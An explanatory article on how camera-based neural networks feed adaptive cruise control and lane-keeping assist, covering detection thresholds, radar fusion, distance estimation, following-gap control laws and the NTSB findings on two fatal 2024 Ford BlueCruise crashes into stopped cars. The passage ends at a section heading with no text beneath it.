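# Camera classifiers in adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assist

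## What the features do and what the camera decides

In ordinary passenger cars, adaptive cruise control assists the driver by braking and accelerating, and lane-keeping assist does so by steering. Both depend on software that works out, many times a second, what is on the road ahead. Much of that information comes from a camera behind the windshield, whose images are processed by a neural network. Engineers train the network on images labeled with the correct answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a car or a lane line looks like. The software that controls the brakes and steering uses these outputs, so a misread image can cause the car to brake, accelerate or steer wrongly.

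### Four features and one combination

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a chosen gap behind the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the same lane. When the lane clears, ACC accelerates back to the set speed. Some versions can follow a lead vehicle to a stop and move off again.

The two steering features have confusingly similar names. Lane-keeping assist briefly corrects the steering when the car approaches or crosses a lane line. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of the lane. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate feature, brakes hard when a collision looks imminent, to avoid the impact or soften it. These definitions follow *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data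 with the US government.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and regulators have adopted its scheme. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), ACC or lane centering alone is Level 1. Using both together is Level 2, or partial driving automation, in which the car controls speed and steering while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE excludes AEB and lane-keeping assist from these levels because they act only for a moment.

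The level depends on which features are on, so a car capable of Level 2 is at Level 1 when the driver uses ACC alone. The level also describes the role the designers expect the driver to play, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using ACC is negligent but is still the driver in SAE's terms.

Each feature has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which its designers meant it to work. In 2022, the domain for Level 2 systems was typically free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, according to SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2022). Few systems then detected traffic lights, because such roads rarely have any. The domain has widened since. S&P Global Mobility (2026), a market analyst, lists traffic-light recognition among the functions of a recent BMW system.

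### How many cars have them

Around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could automate steering and speed together, the International Energy Agency reports in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Ten years earlier, the share was below 1%. Most of these systems require hands on the wheel and work mainly on highways. Hands-free versions made up 10% of 2025 sales in China and 6% in the United States.

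China is well ahead in adopting Level 2 systems as a whole. According to Li's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026), 70% of new passenger cars sold there since the start of 2026 have them, and a mandatory Chinese safety standard for such systems takes effect on January 1, 2027. Across Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, the share rose from 22% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to JATO's *Self driving tech outpaces policy*.

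The American figures are older but list each feature separately. PARTS found that 94% of new vehicles in model year 2023 had AEB, 86% had lane-keeping assist, 68% had ACC and 54% had lane centering, while 34% had a system combining ACC with lane centering. The count covers only vehicles built by the end of July 2023, from nine manufacturers with about 80% of the market. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study of crashes, still uses equipment data with the same cut-off.

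New features take years to spread through the cars on the road, because the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old. The National Safety Council cites an insurance-industry forecast that by 2029 only 24% of registered US vehicles will have adaptive cruise control with lane centering, compared with 55% that will have automatic emergency braking.

### The sensors of one car

The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a useful example because its equipment is on public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the equipment in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), after two of these cars hit stopped vehicles in 2024, killing three people.

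A forward-facing camera at the top of the windshield detects lane lines and objects. The car has five radars, with a mid-range unit in the middle of the front bumper and a short-range unit at each corner. A second camera, on the steering column, tracks the driver's eyes and head. The car also has a detailed map with satellite positioning, and a torque sensor that measures the force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel.

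The operating conditions of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, are an example of a design domain. Its hands-on and hands-free modes both need visible markings on both sides of the lane, a minimum lane width and a road that does not bend too sharply. The hands-on mode works on any type of road at up to 113 mph, while the hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph and only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps. The NTSB notes that AEB is not part of BlueCruise, so a driver can use BlueCruise with AEB switched off.

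### Five questions about one image

Bosch, a large auto parts supplier, states in *How video perception works* that its software uses deep neural networks to detect and classify objects for functions including automated braking and ACC. Detection and classification are only part of the work. On an ordinary highway, the software must determine at least five things, which require different types of output.

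A classifier assigns an image, or part of one, to a category such as "car" or "lane line". A view of a highway contains many things at once, so the network must also locate each one. A network that does both is called a detector. It typically outputs a box around each object, with a label and a score.

Carmakers rarely publish the networks in their production cars, but engineers at the Chinese technology company Baidu have described a comparable design. In *Perceptions of Low-Cost Autonomous Driving*, Choe, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to give each object's type, size, position and orientation in three dimensions. A separate program then follows each object from one image to the next.

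The software uses geometry to decide whether a vehicle is in the car's lane, comparing the vehicle's estimated position with the lane's estimated path. The Baidu engineers use the closest vehicle in the car's path for speed control. Even when a network labels a vehicle correctly, the car can brake wrongly if the software places that vehicle one lane too far to the left.

The camera classifies each lane line as white or yellow and as solid or broken. It also estimates where the line runs relative to the car, either as a single number or as several numbers describing a curve, and the steering depends directly on this estimate.

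To read a road sign, the software detects it and then classifies it by picking from a fixed list of possible signs. The answer "55" is a choice from that list, not a measurement, so it can be wrong by a wide margin as easily as by a narrow one.

*Is the image usable?* Glare, fog or dirt can degrade the image. Software that checks for this sorts the whole image, or regions of it, into categories such as "clear" and "blocked". Of the five tasks, this is the closest to textbook image classification.

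A small error in the camera's position can make an estimated number much too large or too small. Choe and colleagues warn that a change of only 0.3 degrees in the camera's pitch, its tilt up or down, can lead to seriously incorrect control. If the camera sits 1.4 metres above a flat road and the software judges distance by how far below the horizon a car's tyres appear, that angle is about 1.34 degrees for a car 60 metres away. An unnoticed tilt of 0.3 degrees would change the estimated distance to about 49 or 77 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt, even though the network has found the car and labelled it correctly.

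"Image classifier" is therefore a simplification. These cars carry something closer to one network, or a few, with several kinds of output. Choe and colleagues describe how such a network can keep up with the camera by sharing layers between tasks and storing its internal numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. Some recent cars drop the division into tasks and use an "end-to-end" design, in which one network takes in the camera's pixels and outputs the path the car should drive. S&P Global Mobility describes Tesla as an early adopter of this design, with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. An end-to-end network need not produce a separate statement, such as "vehicle, 60 metres ahead", that an engineer could check.

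### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector attaches a score, usually between 0 and 1, to each object it reports. The car acts on a detection only if the score reaches a confidence threshold set by engineers. Reporting a hazard that is not there is a false positive, and missing a real one is a false negative. The table applies two thresholds to four scenes with invented scores.

| What is ahead | Score for "vehicle" | Result at threshold 0.5 | Result at threshold 0.8 |
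|---|---|---|---|
| Car in daylight | 0.97 | Correct | Correct |
| Unlit car at night | 0.62 | Correct | False negative |
| Shadow under a bridge | 0.66 | False positive | Correct |
| Empty road | 0.03 | Correct | Correct |

Raising the threshold removes the false alarm but also makes the camera miss the unlit car. No threshold classifies all four scenes correctly, because the shadow scores higher than the car. Only a better network or further evidence, such as a radar echo, would distinguish them.

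Even a very low false-positive rate matters, because a car spends nearly all its time with nothing dangerous ahead. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour. If the detector raised a false alarm on one image in a million, and the car braked each time, it would brake for nothing about once every nine hours of driving. Requiring an object to persist over several images reduces false alarms but delays the response to real hazards.

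The right threshold also depends on the action it triggers. A needless chime is a nuisance, but braking hard on a highway for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. The NTSB inferred from data recorded by one of the crashed cars that Ford's forward collision warning needs less certainty than its AEB.

A score of 0.9 means that the network is right about nine times out of ten only if testing on a large set of labelled images has shown this. Even then, the match may not hold on roads or in weather unlike those in the set.

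### Cameras with and without radar

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. In Choe and colleagues' comparison, it measures distance and speed along the road accurately but sideways position inaccurately, while a camera has the opposite strengths. At a highway range of 100 metres, a one-degree error in direction shifts a car's measured position sideways by about 1.7 metres, nearly half the width of a 12-foot lane. Radar also picks up echoes from overpasses and bridge supports, which can look like stationary obstacles.

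Sensor fusion combines the two sets of measurements into one estimate of what is around the car. The Baidu engineers use Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that lets each sensor assign part of its weight to "don't know". Suppose the camera assigns 0.6 to "vehicle" and radar assigns 0.7, leaving 0.4 and 0.3 undecided. The method multiplies the undecided weights to get 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so "vehicle" gets the remaining 0.88. Now suppose the camera assigns its 0.6 to "no vehicle" instead. The method discards the conflicting weight, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and rescales the remaining 0.58, which gives "vehicle" (0.7 × 0.4) / 0.58, or about 0.48. A car that brakes only when "vehicle" reaches 0.8 would brake in the first case but not in the second.

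A camera-only car avoids such conflicts and saves the cost of the radar, but it has to estimate distance and speed from images and has no second type of sensor to fall back on when the camera fails. Tesla is the best-known advocate of this approach. According to the IEA, the company is relying on cameras alone to keep down the cost of its robotaxis, which do not yet have approval for driverless operation.

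Whether adding radar helps a car notice hazards depends on how the car combines it with the camera. If either sensor alone can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms than if both must agree. Ford uses different rules for different features. On the Mach-E, radar alone can set off the collision warning when the object is moving, but AEB acts only on fused camera and radar data, and only when confidence in the result is high.

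## How adaptive cruise control follows the car ahead

Two publicly documented systems show the steps from camera image to braking. One is version 2.5 of Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, which uses one camera and one radar to keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. Apollo's *Perception* (2018) describes how the software picks out the lead vehicle from the image. The other is openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which works with many makes of car. Both descriptions are some years old, and newer cars probably carry larger networks, but the controller still needs the lead vehicle's distance and speed.

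Apollo's network finds lane lines and objects, and sorts the objects into passenger vehicles, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A mattress on the road fits none of these categories, so the network must either mislabel it or leave it out. The Baidu engineers acknowledge that separate networks for lanes and objects usually perform better, but they chose a shared one because two would need more computing power and take longer to run.

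### Distance from one camera

A box drawn on an image has no distance attached. Software can work one out from where the vehicle's tyres meet the road, because on a flat road more distant points appear closer to the horizon. Let H be the camera's height above the road, f its focal length in pixels, and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the tyres. A line of sight from the camera to the tyres drops H metres over a distance of Z metres. Inside the camera, the same line drops y pixels over f pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so y/f = H/Z, which gives

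Z = fH / y

In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (2003), Stein, Mano and Shashua analysed how this kind of geometry limits the accuracy of distance and speed estimates. They also built a camera-only ACC and drove it for thousands of miles on highways.

Differentiating the formula explains the limit on distance. An error of one pixel in y changes the estimate by about Z²/(fH), so doubling the distance quadruples the error. The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.2 metres above the road.

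| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Approximate error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 48 | 0.5 m |
| 50 m | 24 | 2.1 m |
| 100 m | 12 | 8.3 m |

At 100 metres, the distance estimate depends on a strip of the image just 12 pixels high, between the horizon and the lead vehicle's tyres. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the camera supplier Mobileye, lists the main sources of error as misplacing the vehicle's bottom edge, misplacing the horizon, and roads that are not flat. If the lead vehicle is 100 metres away on a stretch of road just half a metre higher than the formula assumes, its tyres appear 7 pixels below the horizon instead of 12, and the formula gives 171 metres.

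Bumps also tilt the camera. Choe and colleagues recalibrate the camera's position in every frame. They estimate sudden tilts by tracking stationary objects in the image, because the car's motion-sensor readings are too noisy to use directly.

The software can also estimate distance from the vehicle's width. A vehicle W metres wide that spans w pixels is at a distance of fW/w, wherever the horizon is. But W is unknown, and it differs greatly between a motorcycle and a truck. Because a vehicle's real width stays the same while its distance changes, Stein and colleagues average the width estimate over many frames, then divide it by the width in the latest image to get the current distance. Apollo also estimates distance from the width, height or area of the box.

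In openpilot, a neural network called Supercombo estimates the lead vehicle's distance and speed from a sequence of camera images, according to *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024). A trained network can use more clues than a single formula can, but it still has very few pixels to work with when the vehicle is far away.

### Following a vehicle from frame to frame

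Speed is harder for a camera to measure than distance because the camera can only infer it from changes between images, as the BMW engineer Seyffarth explains in *Design and Analysis of an Image-based ACC Controller*. If a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, a camera taking 30 images a second sees the gap shrink by 17 centimetres between images, which moves the tyres in the image by 0.08 of a pixel. Over half a second, they move about 1.3 pixels, which is enough to measure roughly.

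The software has to determine which boxes in successive frames belong to the same vehicle. A tracker predicts where each known vehicle should appear next, matches new detections to those predictions, and corrects its estimates. Apollo's tracker compares position, box shape and appearance. It can also keep several possible pairings open until later frames show which is correct. This helps when one vehicle passes behind another.

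The correction step usually combines prediction and measurement, as in the Kalman filter that Stein and colleagues use for vehicle width. In a simplified version, the tracker moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards each new measurement. A single measurement that is 8 metres too long then shifts the estimate by only 0.8 metres, and the following measurements soon correct it.

Smoothing sensor measurements delays the car's response. For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 models under ACC. From the cars' responses to a lead vehicle, they estimated sensing delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, including any time spent smoothing noisy measurements. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), a car travels almost 25 metres during the longest of those delays.

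The software can warn of a collision without calculating the distance to the car ahead. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues compute the time left before a collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. If a vehicle's image grows by 5% in half a second and the closing speed stays constant, the collision is 0.5/0.05 = 10 seconds away, whatever the vehicle's real width. However, a controller that must hold a chosen gap in metres still needs the distance.

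### What radar adds, and who overrules whom

The camera measures direction very well but distance poorly. With the focal length used above, a one-pixel sideways error at 100 metres shifts the vehicle's estimated position by only 10 centimetres, while a one-pixel error in height changes its estimated distance by 8.3 metres. Radar has the opposite strengths. Apollo matches camera and radar objects by location, size and time of measurement, then gives the camera more weight for sideways position and the radar more weight for distance.

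This works well when both sensors have found the vehicle. When only one has, the software needs a rule, and Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, set out the one openpilot used at the time:

1. If the car is moving slowly and a vehicle is close, use the nearest radar detection.
2. Otherwise, if the camera network has no lead vehicle with a confidence above 50%, report that there is none.
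3. If it does have one, use the best-matching radar detection, or the camera's own estimate if no radar detection matches.

In the second step, the software can disregard a radar detection if the camera network's confidence is too low. In one simulated scene, a cyclist cut in from the right, 2.9 metres ahead of the car. Radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, which was nearly right. The camera network's best candidate for a lead vehicle was 11.8 metres away and had a confidence of 13.5%, so the software reported no lead vehicle. The car accelerated and hit the cyclist.

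Zhong and colleagues searched for such scenes automatically, testing this rule and a second, widely used fusion method. They reran each crash with a rule that always picked whichever sensor was closer to the truth, and attributed the crash to fusion only if it then disappeared. They found more than 150 such fusion errors. No real car could use the replacement rule, because it relies on the simulator's knowledge of the true positions. The count also doesn't indicate how often these crashes would happen on the road, because the search deliberately sought them out. But the results do show that a car can hit something one of its sensors has located correctly.

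Simply removing the camera's veto would bring back the false alarms it prevents, such as radar echoes from a bridge.

### Choosing the lead vehicle

On a busy highway the software may be tracking a dozen vehicles, but ACC adjusts the car's speed to only one of them. Apollo projects each vehicle's three-dimensional box onto the ground to check which vehicles are in the car's own lane, then follows the closest one in that lane.

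The check depends on the lane lines as much as on the vehicles. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane 100 metres ahead lies about 5 metres to the side of where the car is pointing. That is more than the width of a 12-foot lane, so software that assumed a straight road would pick a vehicle from the next lane. Apollo keeps a history of the lane lines to guard against brief detection errors. It shifts this history to match the car's movement and uses it in place of any newly detected line that disagrees. Its documentation still warns drivers to avoid sharp bends, intersections and roads with dotted lane lines.

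The system is also more likely to select the wrong target at long range, Ford representatives told the NTSB. This matters at high speed, when the car has to detect vehicles far ahead.

### From gap to acceleration

Once the software has a lead vehicle, it needs a rule for following it. A standard one is the constant time-gap law:

a = k₁(d − d₀ − τv) + k₂(v_lead − v)

Here a is the commanded acceleration, d the gap to the lead vehicle, v the car's own speed and v_lead the lead vehicle's speed. The desired gap is d₀ + τv, where d₀ is the gap the car keeps at a standstill and τ is the extra gap in seconds of travel. The driver changes τ by choosing a closer or longer following setting. The first term corrects a gap that is too long or too short, and the second corrects a difference in speed. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each.

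Gunter and colleagues fitted this law, with a sensing delay added, to their seven cars. The fitted time gap ranged from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds, depending on the car and the setting. The cars' code is secret, so the fit describes their behaviour rather than their programming. The fit was generally least accurate when the lead vehicle briefly slowed down.

*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) uses values fitted to road measurements: k₁ = 0.053, k₂ = 0.293, τ = 0.937 seconds and d₀ = 10.8 metres. Suppose a car with these values is travelling at its set speed of 25 metres per second when it comes within 50 metres of a vehicle travelling at a steady 20 metres per second.

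The wanted gap at that speed is 34.2 metres. Since the actual gap is longer, the first term alone would make the car speed up, by 0.84 metres per second squared. The second term is 0.293 × (20 − 25) = −1.47, and the sum is −0.63, which is gentle braking. The next few seconds look like this if the car obeys every command at once:

| Time | Gap | Speed | Commanded acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 m | 25.0 m/s | −0.63 m/s² |
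| 2 s | 41.3 m | 23.7 m/s | −0.65 m/s² |
| 4 s | 35.1 m | 22.5 m/s | −0.56 m/s² |
| 6 s | 31.2 m | 21.5 m/s | −0.43 m/s² |
| 8 s | 28.9 m | 20.8 m/s | −0.30 m/s² |

The gap shrinks to about 27.6 metres before settling at 29.5, and most passengers would hardly notice the braking.

The constants also determine which perception errors matter most. An error of 1 metre per second in the lead vehicle's speed changes the command as much as an error of 5.5 metres in its distance. This is a good reason to use radar, which precisely measures the speed that a camera has to infer. Choosing the wrong vehicle is worse than either error. If the software mistakenly follows a car in the next lane that is 20 metres ahead and travelling at 20 metres per second, the command at time zero becomes −2.2 instead of −0.63, and the driver behind sees sudden braking for no visible reason.

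Such braking can get worse as it passes down a line of cars. Under this law, ignoring delays, a disturbance shrinks from car to car only if k₂τ + ½k₁τ² is at least 1. Shang and Wang's values give 0.30, which is below the threshold. Gunter and colleagues found that all seven cars they tested amplified disturbances, and they confirmed this for one model on the road. In that road test, a lead vehicle slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and each of the seven identical cars following it under ACC braked harder than the one in front. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum for its ACC, and control returned to the driver.

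Some systems plan further ahead than this formula does. The openpilot controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly computes a series of future speeds and applies only the start of each series. But its inputs are much the same as the formula's. The planner in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* takes the state of the lead vehicle, the driver's set speed and the car's own motion, and returns an acceleration.

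### When the lead vehicle disappears from the data

Seyffarth describes a controller that computes two accelerations, one for reaching the set speed and one for keeping the gap to the lead vehicle, and applies the lower one. Shang and Wang calculate the acceleration for reaching the set speed as 0.40 × (set speed − current speed).

At 4 seconds in the table, the car has slowed to 22.5 metres per second. The set-speed rule gives 0.40 × (25 − 22.5) = +1.0, and the gap law gives −0.56. The controller applies −0.56, so the car keeps braking. If the lead vehicle were missing from the input but still on the road, only the +1.0 would remain, and the car would stop braking and accelerate towards a vehicle 35 metres ahead.

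Three seconds after losing the vehicle ahead, the car is travelling at 24.2 metres per second with a gap of 24.5 metres. If the software had kept detecting the lead vehicle, the speed would have been 21.1 metres per second and the gap 29.9 metres. If the detection returns then, the gap law commands braking of 1.7 metres per second squared, more than two and a half times the hardest braking in the uninterrupted approach. If it never returns, and neither the driver nor AEB intervenes, the car hits the vehicle ahead about 8 seconds after losing it. In Shang and Wang's simulation of a line of cars with the gap law switched off, the first follower similarly hit the lead vehicle after 40.9 seconds.

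If the system misses a vehicle ahead while the car is below its set speed, the controller accelerates. The controller is working correctly, because an overlooked vehicle and an empty lane give it identical input. The same thing happens when the camera detects a vehicle but the software assigns it to the wrong lane, or when designers program the software to ignore a detection, as Ford does for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

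Designers can soften the effect by limiting acceleration. In the openpilot code, the normal ACC mode caps it at 1.6 metres per second squared from a standstill, falling to 0.8 at 25 metres per second. The programmers limit it further in bends to "avoid accelerating when losing the target in turns", according to their comment. Seyffarth also limits the controller, in his example to 1.2 metres per second squared of acceleration and 3 of braking, so that a driver can still manage the car if the system reacts wrongly. These caps give the driver more time to react, but the car still speeds up, and a braking limit also restricts how hard ACC can slow down once it finds the vehicle again.

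### Errors that last

In this example, one missed frame would hardly matter, because accelerating at 1.0 m/s² for a thirtieth of a second adds about 3 centimetres per second to the car's speed. Three seconds of missed frames put the car in a much worse position. Safety therefore depends on how long an error lasts, which the usual measure of a network's accuracy, the share of images it gets wrong, does not show.

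At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 0.1% produces 108 wrong frames an hour. If these errors fell at random, a system could easily filter them out by waiting for three frames in a row to agree. Any three consecutive frames would have a one-in-a-billion chance of all being wrong, so a run of three would occur about once in 9,000 hours of driving. Designers use rules of this kind. The system in *Vision and Radar Fusion for Identification of Vehicles in Traffic* waits until a radar object has appeared in three consecutive frames before it checks the camera image for a car. openpilot gives a collision warning only when a counter of predicted crashes exceeds two, a precaution its programmers attribute to "glitchy" radar.

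But the same 108 frames could come in one unbroken run, which would leave the car without a detected lead vehicle for 3.6 seconds. Runs like this are likely because consecutive images are similar. When a car closes at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the vehicle's image grows by about 0.3% from one frame to the next. If the network fails to recognise an oddly shaped trailer against a low sun, it will probably fail again a thirtieth of a second later for the same reason.

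Smoothing does not help when an unusual scene makes every measurement wrong in the same way. The simplified tracker described earlier moved its estimate only 0.8 metres in response to one measurement that was 8 metres too long. If every measurement is 8 metres too long, its estimate includes 65% of the error after 10 frames and 96% after 30 frames, or one second. The smoothed distance is then wrong by 7.7 metres but looks as steady as a correct one. A tracker can also keep predicting the position of a vehicle that the camera no longer detects, but only for a short time, since the vehicle may have left the lane.

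Radar can end such a run because low sun does not affect it, provided the fusion rule lets radar act without the camera's agreement. The other remedy is to train the network on more varied images, so that fewer scenes are unusual to it. Choe and colleagues recommend spreading training images evenly over times of day, weather and types of road, since ordinary driving produces far more of some conditions than others. Their test cars also save data automatically around events such as another vehicle cutting in or the lead vehicle leaving the lane. These methods cover the conditions that engineers have thought to list and the events that their cars have encountered.

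## Why cars under adaptive cruise control hit stopped vehicles

ACC slows for stopped traffic every day, and drivers come to rely on it, but the same car may drive at full speed into a vehicle that has broken down on an open highway. In a traffic jam, the ACC has usually been following the vehicle ahead since before it stopped. A broken-down vehicle is already standing still when the sensors first detect it, as are the signs, bridges and barriers along every highway. The software has to distinguish the vehicle from these objects at long range. Failing to brake for the vehicle can cause a crash, and so can braking for a sign or a bridge.

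### Telling a stopped car from a bridge

Radar is best at measuring how fast an object is approaching. If a car is travelling at 70 mph and the one ahead at 50, the gap closes at 20 mph. Nothing fixed to the ground approaches that slowly, so the echo almost certainly comes from traffic. But a stopped car approaches at 70 mph, as does every bridge and road sign, so radar cannot use speed to tell them apart.

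Height could help distinguish a stopped vehicle from a bridge over the road, but many car radars measure height poorly. A bridge 5 metres higher than the radar is less than 3 degrees above it at 100 metres, and less than 2 degrees at 150 metres. A slight dip or rise in the road can hide a difference that small.

The camera therefore has to recognise the stopped car early. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a steady rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. ACC brakes gently, at no more than 3 m/s² in Seyffarth's example, while AEB can brake at about 1 g, or 9.8 m/s². The last column of the table assumes a stopped car 1.8 metres wide and the same camera as the earlier examples, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

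| Speed | Stopping distance at 3 m/s² | Stopping distance at 1 g | Width of the stopped car in the image when gentle braking must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 67 m | 21 m | 27 pixels |
| 65 mph | 141 m | 43 m | 13 pixels |
| 72 mph | 173 m | 53 m | 10 pixels |

These distances allow no time for the software to react or the brakes to build up force. At 72 mph, ACC would have to begin braking when the object is ten pixels wide in the camera image. AEB can start braking later, when the object's image is more than three times as wide, but that leaves almost no time to spare.

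### What a threshold trades away

Stopped cars are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car passes under 1,000 bridges and signs for every stopped car it meets in its lane, and that its software flags 95% of stopped cars as hazards but also wrongly flags 1% of the overhead structures. For each stopped car, the software raises on average 0.95 correct alarms and 10 false ones. If the car braked at every alarm, only about 9% of its braking (0.95/10.95) would be justified.

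Engineers can raise the confidence threshold. Suppose the software now flags only one structure in 2,000, but also only 60% of stopped cars. It then produces 0.6 correct alarms for every 0.5 false ones, so 55% of the braking is justified. However, the car now misses 40 stopped cars in 100 instead of 5.

Which setting is better depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a flagged object really is a stopped car, F the cost of braking for nothing, and M the cost of failing to brake for a real one. Braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

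p > F / (F + M)

M is smaller than the harm of a crash, because the driver may brake when the car does not. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless slowdown. If drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 misses, then M equals F, and the car should brake only when p is above 50%. If drivers catch just 9 in 10, M is 100 times F, and the car should brake whenever p is above about 1%. The car should therefore brake immediately for an alarm with a 9% chance of being right under the second assumption, but not under the first. Setting the threshold therefore requires an assumption about how attentive drivers are.

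### Ford's 65 mph rule

Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow down for a stationary vehicle even when the sensors detect it. The NTSB reports that Ford defines a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The definition includes a car that broke down ten minutes before the ACC vehicle arrived, but not one that brakes to a halt while the ACC is following it.

Ford told investigators that it was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about how sudden, unexplained braking would affect surrounding traffic. Another reason was the greater risk of picking the wrong target at long range. Below 65 mph the rule does not apply, but the ACC still brakes only if the software classifies the object as a real hazard. The ACC may also fail to slow for a stationary vehicle during a sudden lane change.

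In the invented example, Ford's rule eliminates all of the ACC's alarms from stationary objects, both false and correct. Better evidence from the camera makes no difference, because the ACC ignores it above the cut-off. Only AEB and the driver can then respond to a stationary object.

The owner's manual warns that ACC is not a crash warning or avoidance system, but does not mention the cut-off speed. The exact speed is uncertain. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h). This uncertainty does not matter for the two fatal crashes, since both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph.

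### Two seconds in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode was travelling at about 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking or swerving and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

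One of the Ford's computers stored five readings a second for the last two seconds. The table condenses these readings, which the NTSB published. Confidence runs from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5.

| Time before impact | Ford's speed | Vehicle reported ahead | Distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | Moving | 71 m | 0 |
| 1.8 s | 71.0 mph | Moving | 71 m | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | None | – | 0 |
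| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | Stationary | 15 m | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 72.0 mph | Stationary | 8 m | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had been ahead of the Ford and had just swerved around the stopped cars. According to the readings, it was about 15 feet to the right, in the next lane. The stopped Elantra was closer, in the Ford's own lane, at a distance the NTSB estimated as 209 feet (64 metres). The software reported nothing for the next six readings.

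Stopping from 72 mph at 1 g takes about 53 metres, plus about 6 metres for the 0.2 seconds the NTSB allows for the brakes to reach full force. To stop in time, the car had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before the impact point, when the software was still reporting the Genesis.

Later braking would still have reduced the impact speed, but the benefit shrinks quickly with delay. Under the same assumptions, braking from 1.5 seconds before the impact point would have cut the speed to about 33 mph, and braking from 1.0 second before it to about 52 mph. The Elantra first appeared in the data when it was 15 metres away, and full braking from then would have cut the impact speed only to about 66 mph.

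The car did not brake even then. Its forward camera never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks radar alone probably picked up the Elantra at 0.4 seconds. Radar alone is not enough to trigger this car's AEB. The system requested a collision warning, which takes less to trigger, only in the last fifth of a second, and the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it.

The car's checks for a blocked lens gave normal readings, so a blockage does not seem to explain the camera's failure. The camera's stored image from one second before impact shows a car in the left lane about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person beside it. That image is only 120 by 160 pixels, and the network presumably worked from a sharper one. The camera had captured a recognisable image of the car ahead, but the software did not report that car as a threat.

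The system tracks many objects, but this computer stores only the one chosen as the lead vehicle, so "None" could mean either that the sensors missed the Elantra or that the software detected it weakly and did not select it. An engineer would fix a missed detection with a better sensor or network, and a failure to select the car with a different selection rule.

The recording also starts too late to show when the Genesis moved aside. The shape of the road allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet (160 metres), about five seconds of travel at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis may have blocked part of it. Even an unobstructed 160 metres is less than the 173 metres that gentle ACC braking needs to stop a car from 72 mph. From the posted 45 mph, it would have needed 67 metres.

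### San Antonio

Eight days earlier, on the evening of February 24, another Mach-E using BlueCruise had hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died.

This road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds of travel. A driver ahead had swerved around the Honda, but she estimated that she did so at least five seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her car had not kept the Honda hidden until the last moment. An obstructed view, which may have contributed to the Philadelphia crash, therefore cannot explain this one.

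Nobody knows what the Ford's sensors detected. The computer that stored the Philadelphia readings saved no data from this crash, possibly because it lost power in the collision. Data from the airbag computer show only that AEB was switched on and never requested braking.

Even partial braking might have saved the Honda's driver. In a study of US crash data cited by the NTSB, the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. AEB can therefore help even when the car is going too fast for it to prevent a collision, if it activates.

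### How the investigators divided the blame

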